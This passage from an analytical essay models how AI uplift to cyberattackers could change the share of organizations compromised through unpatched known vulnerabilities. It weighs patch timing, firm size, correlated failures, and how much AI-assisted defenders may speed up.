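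In the middle case, 0.7% of systems would fall without uplift and 1.3% with it. This assumes that uplift doubles the number of attempts, which is within the range of 1.3 to 2.2 times implied by SaferAI's most likely values.

The 0.7% figure is also uncertain. It combines data on insured companies with Verizon's data on breaches, some of which began with zero-days. Large companies make claims more often than the average policyholder, so the starting point for organizations like the ones Moody's rates may be higher than 0.7%.

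The high result is about 500 times the low one, but each requires all four factors to be at their extremes at once. The last column of the table is more useful, and shows that the one measured factor changes the result 2.4-fold, while the chance of an attempt changes it tenfold. Better scanning alone would therefore narrow the range only slightly.

### Would repeated attempts bring down the rest?

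In the middle case, a serious attempt on an exposed organization has a 6.6% chance of success (60% × 11%). That figure could reflect luck or lasting differences between organizations, and the two have very different implications once attempts take little effort.

Suppose attackers make ten attempts at each of 400 exposed organizations in a population of 1,000. If every attempt has an independent 6.6% chance of success, about half of the exposed organizations (1 − 0.934¹⁰) are eventually compromised. That is almost 200 organizations, or about 20% of the population. If instead attempts always succeed against the same 6.6% of exposed organizations and always fail against the rest, the first round compromises about 26 organizations and the next nine rounds add none.

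Some evidence suggests that some organizations are consistently better defended than others. Australian government bodies with strong multifactor authentication were usually strong on the other defences too, so an attacker who fails once has probably met a well-run organization. But luck also plays a part, since different professionals mostly found different flaws in Lin and colleagues' university test. The share that could fall to persistent automated attackers therefore lies between 2.6% and 20% even with the middle values, although repeated failures also give defenders more chances to notice.

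### Corrections in both directions

Bitsight's scans could detect only about 35% of the KEV catalog when Moody's did its analysis. If the undetected KEVs were as common as the detected ones and occurred independently, the exposed share would be 1 − 0.6^(1/0.35), or 77%, and the share that could fall would rise from 2.6% to 5.1%. The true correction is probably smaller, because many of the missing KEVs are in software that an attacker cannot reach from the internet, and organizations with one old flaw tend to have others.

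False positives, by contrast, would lower the estimate. SaferAI's 60% applies only if the flaw is really there, but Huang and colleagues found that another tool contradicted most of the labels Shodan based on version numbers alone. Bitsight's error rate may be much lower. If half of the organizations that appear exposed have no real KEV, the share that could be compromised drops to 1.3%.

Layered defences could halve the share again. Moody's mostly rates large organizations, which are more likely than SaferAI's small firms to have staff watching for intruders. With both reductions, only 0.7% of organizations could fall to a single attempt. That is about the share already estimated to fall each year, so every exposed organization would have to face a serious attempt annually. Either the two reductions are too large, what the scanners miss offsets them, or attackers often try more than once.

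The calculation should also include stolen or misused credentials, which began 13% of the breaches in Verizon's data, compared with 31% for exploited flaws. If automation helps both methods equally, adding credentials multiplies the result by 44/31, or about 1.4. That would raise today's figure from 0.7% to 1.0% and the figure under uplift from 1.3% to 1.9%. Including phishing would raise both figures further.

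### What is a three-week head start worth?

Automation may also let attackers reach a new flaw sooner. In Verizon's data for 2025, 68% of KEV instances were still open seven days after CISA listed the flaw, and 35% were open after 28 days. Attackers who arrive on day 7 would therefore find 1.9 times as many open instances as those who arrive on day 28. Counting from when a scanner first detects the flaw, about 60% remain open after a week, which would make the ratio 1.7 if the day-28 share were the same. Both measures cover only organizations that run scanners, and neither counts from the day attackers obtain an exploit.

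The head start is worth much less later on. The table below assumes that owners patch at a constant rate between Verizon's milestones.

| Original arrival | Three weeks sooner | Open at original arrival | Open three weeks sooner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 28 | Day 7 | 35% | 68% | 1.9 |
| Day 44 | Day 23 | 31% | 41% | 1.3 |
| Day 91 | Day 70 | 21% | 25% | 1.2 |
| Day 182 | Day 161 | 13% | 15% | 1.1 |

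Day 44 is included because it matches Flashpoint's average time from disclosure to first exploitation in 2025. An attacker working at that pace who arrived three weeks sooner would find about a third more open instances. The gain is also smaller where patching is slow. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* cites evidence that organizations fix between 6.6% and 27.1% of their flaws each month. At constant rates in that range, an attacker who arrived three weeks sooner would find 5% to 24% more open instances.

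When the number of open instances nearly doubles, the number of exposed organizations grows by less, because some organizations have several affected machines. An organization with one affected machine has a 35% chance of being open on day 28 and a 68% chance on day 7. With five machines that staff patch independently, the chance that at least one is open is 88% on day 28 and almost 100% on day 7. Faster attacks therefore expose more small organizations and give attackers more ways into large ones that would have been exposed anyway.

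The bounded estimate also can't simply be multiplied by the speed gain. The 40% in that estimate have flaws that have been visible for at least 45 days, which are open to slow and fast attackers alike. Attacking sooner adds only organizations that would otherwise have patched in time. Even if faster attacks exposed every organization that had a visible KEV at any point in 2025, the exposed share would rise from 40% to 60%, and the share that would fall through a known flaw would rise from 1.3% to 2.0%. This limit is slightly too low, because Bitsight misses new flaws that organizations fix before it begins detecting them.

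### Organizations, machines and size

The share is different if we count machines instead of firms. The table below again uses the invented population of 1,000 firms with 100,000 machines. It gives small firms the exposure that Moody's found in the smallest tenth of its sample by digital footprint, medium firms that of the whole sample, and large firms that of the largest tenth. In each group, 3.3% of exposed firms fall in a year, which is the product of the other three middle values.

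| | Small | Medium | Large | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 900 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Exposed through an old KEV | 7.2% | 40% | 78% | 11% |
| Share that would fall in a year | 0.24% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 0.36% |
| Expected victims | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.26 | 3.6 |
| Machines the victims own | 43 | 356 | 1,416 | 1,815 (1.8%) |

On average, 0.36% of firms fall, but they own 1.8% of the machines. The machine figure is an upper limit because it is calculated as if an intruder who harms a firm reaches its whole network. If intruders typically reached only a tenth of a large firm's machines, the share of machines would drop to 0.5%.

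Small firms probably do worse than the table suggests. Even the smallest organizations Moody's rates are unlike a dental practice, and a small firm with no visible KEV can still have a password for sale. In the British survey, 57% of micro businesses did not report requiring two-factor authentication. If the table used 57% as the exposure of small firms and kept the 3.3%, about 17 of them would fall each year instead of two. The share of all firms that fall would rise fivefold to 1.8%, but the share of machines only from 1.8% to 2.1%. Nobody has measured whether the 3.3% applies to passwords, so this calculation mainly shows that the number of victims depends on small firms and the number of machines on large ones.

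SaferAI's models also suggest that improvements in AI would increase ransomware risk most for small firms. In the models, more gangs attack small businesses as AI improves and successful attacks on them increase sharply, while at large companies the number of attackers barely changes and successful attacks rise only modestly.

### Shared software can make organizations fall together

As with a shared provider, the average can include rare but very bad years. An average of 13 victims a year per 1,000 organizations could mean about 13 every year. It could also mean nine in most years and 109 in one year out of 25, when attackers use a flaw in a common product to get into many organizations before those organizations patch it.

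Automation makes such years more likely if it lets several gangs attack every user of a product within days. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a further effect, in which unfixed flaws raise both the chance that an attacker gets into one system and the chance that the intrusion spreads to connected ones. The four-factor calculation treats each organization separately, so it would not account for that spread.

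CyberCube's *AI Demands New Approach to Cyber Underwriting* argues that if companies come to run their core operations on AI, many will share the same suppliers of models, cloud services and computing power, so a failure at one supplier could cause losses across many sectors at once. It asks insurers' catastrophe modelers to start including this newer kind of dependence.

### Do defenders speed up too?

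The scenario assumes that defenders keep behaving as they did in 2025, which is probably too pessimistic. *Demystifying the Mythos* argues that AI may help defenders most by speeding up fixes, for example by drafting patches and identifying which exposed flaws matter.

But matching the attackers' speed may not be enough. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats flaws as jobs waiting in a queue. When AI makes both sides four times as fast, the average number of open flaws stays the same, but successful attacks may become more frequent. Suppose 100 flaws appear each month, each stays open for a month, and attackers exploit 2% of them before staff fix them. If everything happens four times as fast, 400 flaws appear each month and each stays open for about a week. About 100 are still open at any time, but attackers now exploit eight a month instead of two. When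 only the attackers speed up, the number of open flaws also rises, and the rate of exploitation rises more than proportionally.

The best evidence on real defenders comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organizations, mostly large US technology firms at first, early access to Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared those firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix the ones reported to them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds from 1.4%, but much of that fall is due to the larger number of disclosures. The number of exploited flaws is more informative, and it did not rise even though attackers had twice as many published flaws to study.

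The benefit may also extend beyond the firms with access. Outside researchers who had worked only on those firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in them after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products.

These results concern software vendors, and Mosk points out that a vendor releasing a fix does not mean users have installed it. In this scenario, attackers exploit flaws for which organizations have failed to install the available patches, so a vendor that finds twice as many flaws could even add to the backlog. Defenders would lower the estimate more directly by automating patch installation or removing old machines from the internet.

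### Will attackers want more victims?

The chance of an attempt rises from 28% to 50% only if attackers can use the extra access. If another shortage, such as too few ways to turn ransoms into spendable money, already limits the number of victims, attempts will stay near today's level, and the share of systems that fall through known flaws will stay at about 0.7%.

In SaferAI's account of a ransomware gang, Murray and colleagues assume that half of all attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days, for an average of 4.25 days. Six people working full-time could start about six attempts a week, after some rounding. But they set the practical limit at three a week, because a gang of ten would struggle to manage more. Software that did the technical work but not the coordination might leave that limit in place.

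Poireault reports that Moody's sees high computing costs and restricted access to the best models as the main barriers to large autonomous campaigns, and expects both to be temporary. AISI estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months. Moody's also expects small and mid-sized companies to become more worthwhile targets as attacks get cheaper. The number of victims could then grow even if attempts against large organizations did not increase.
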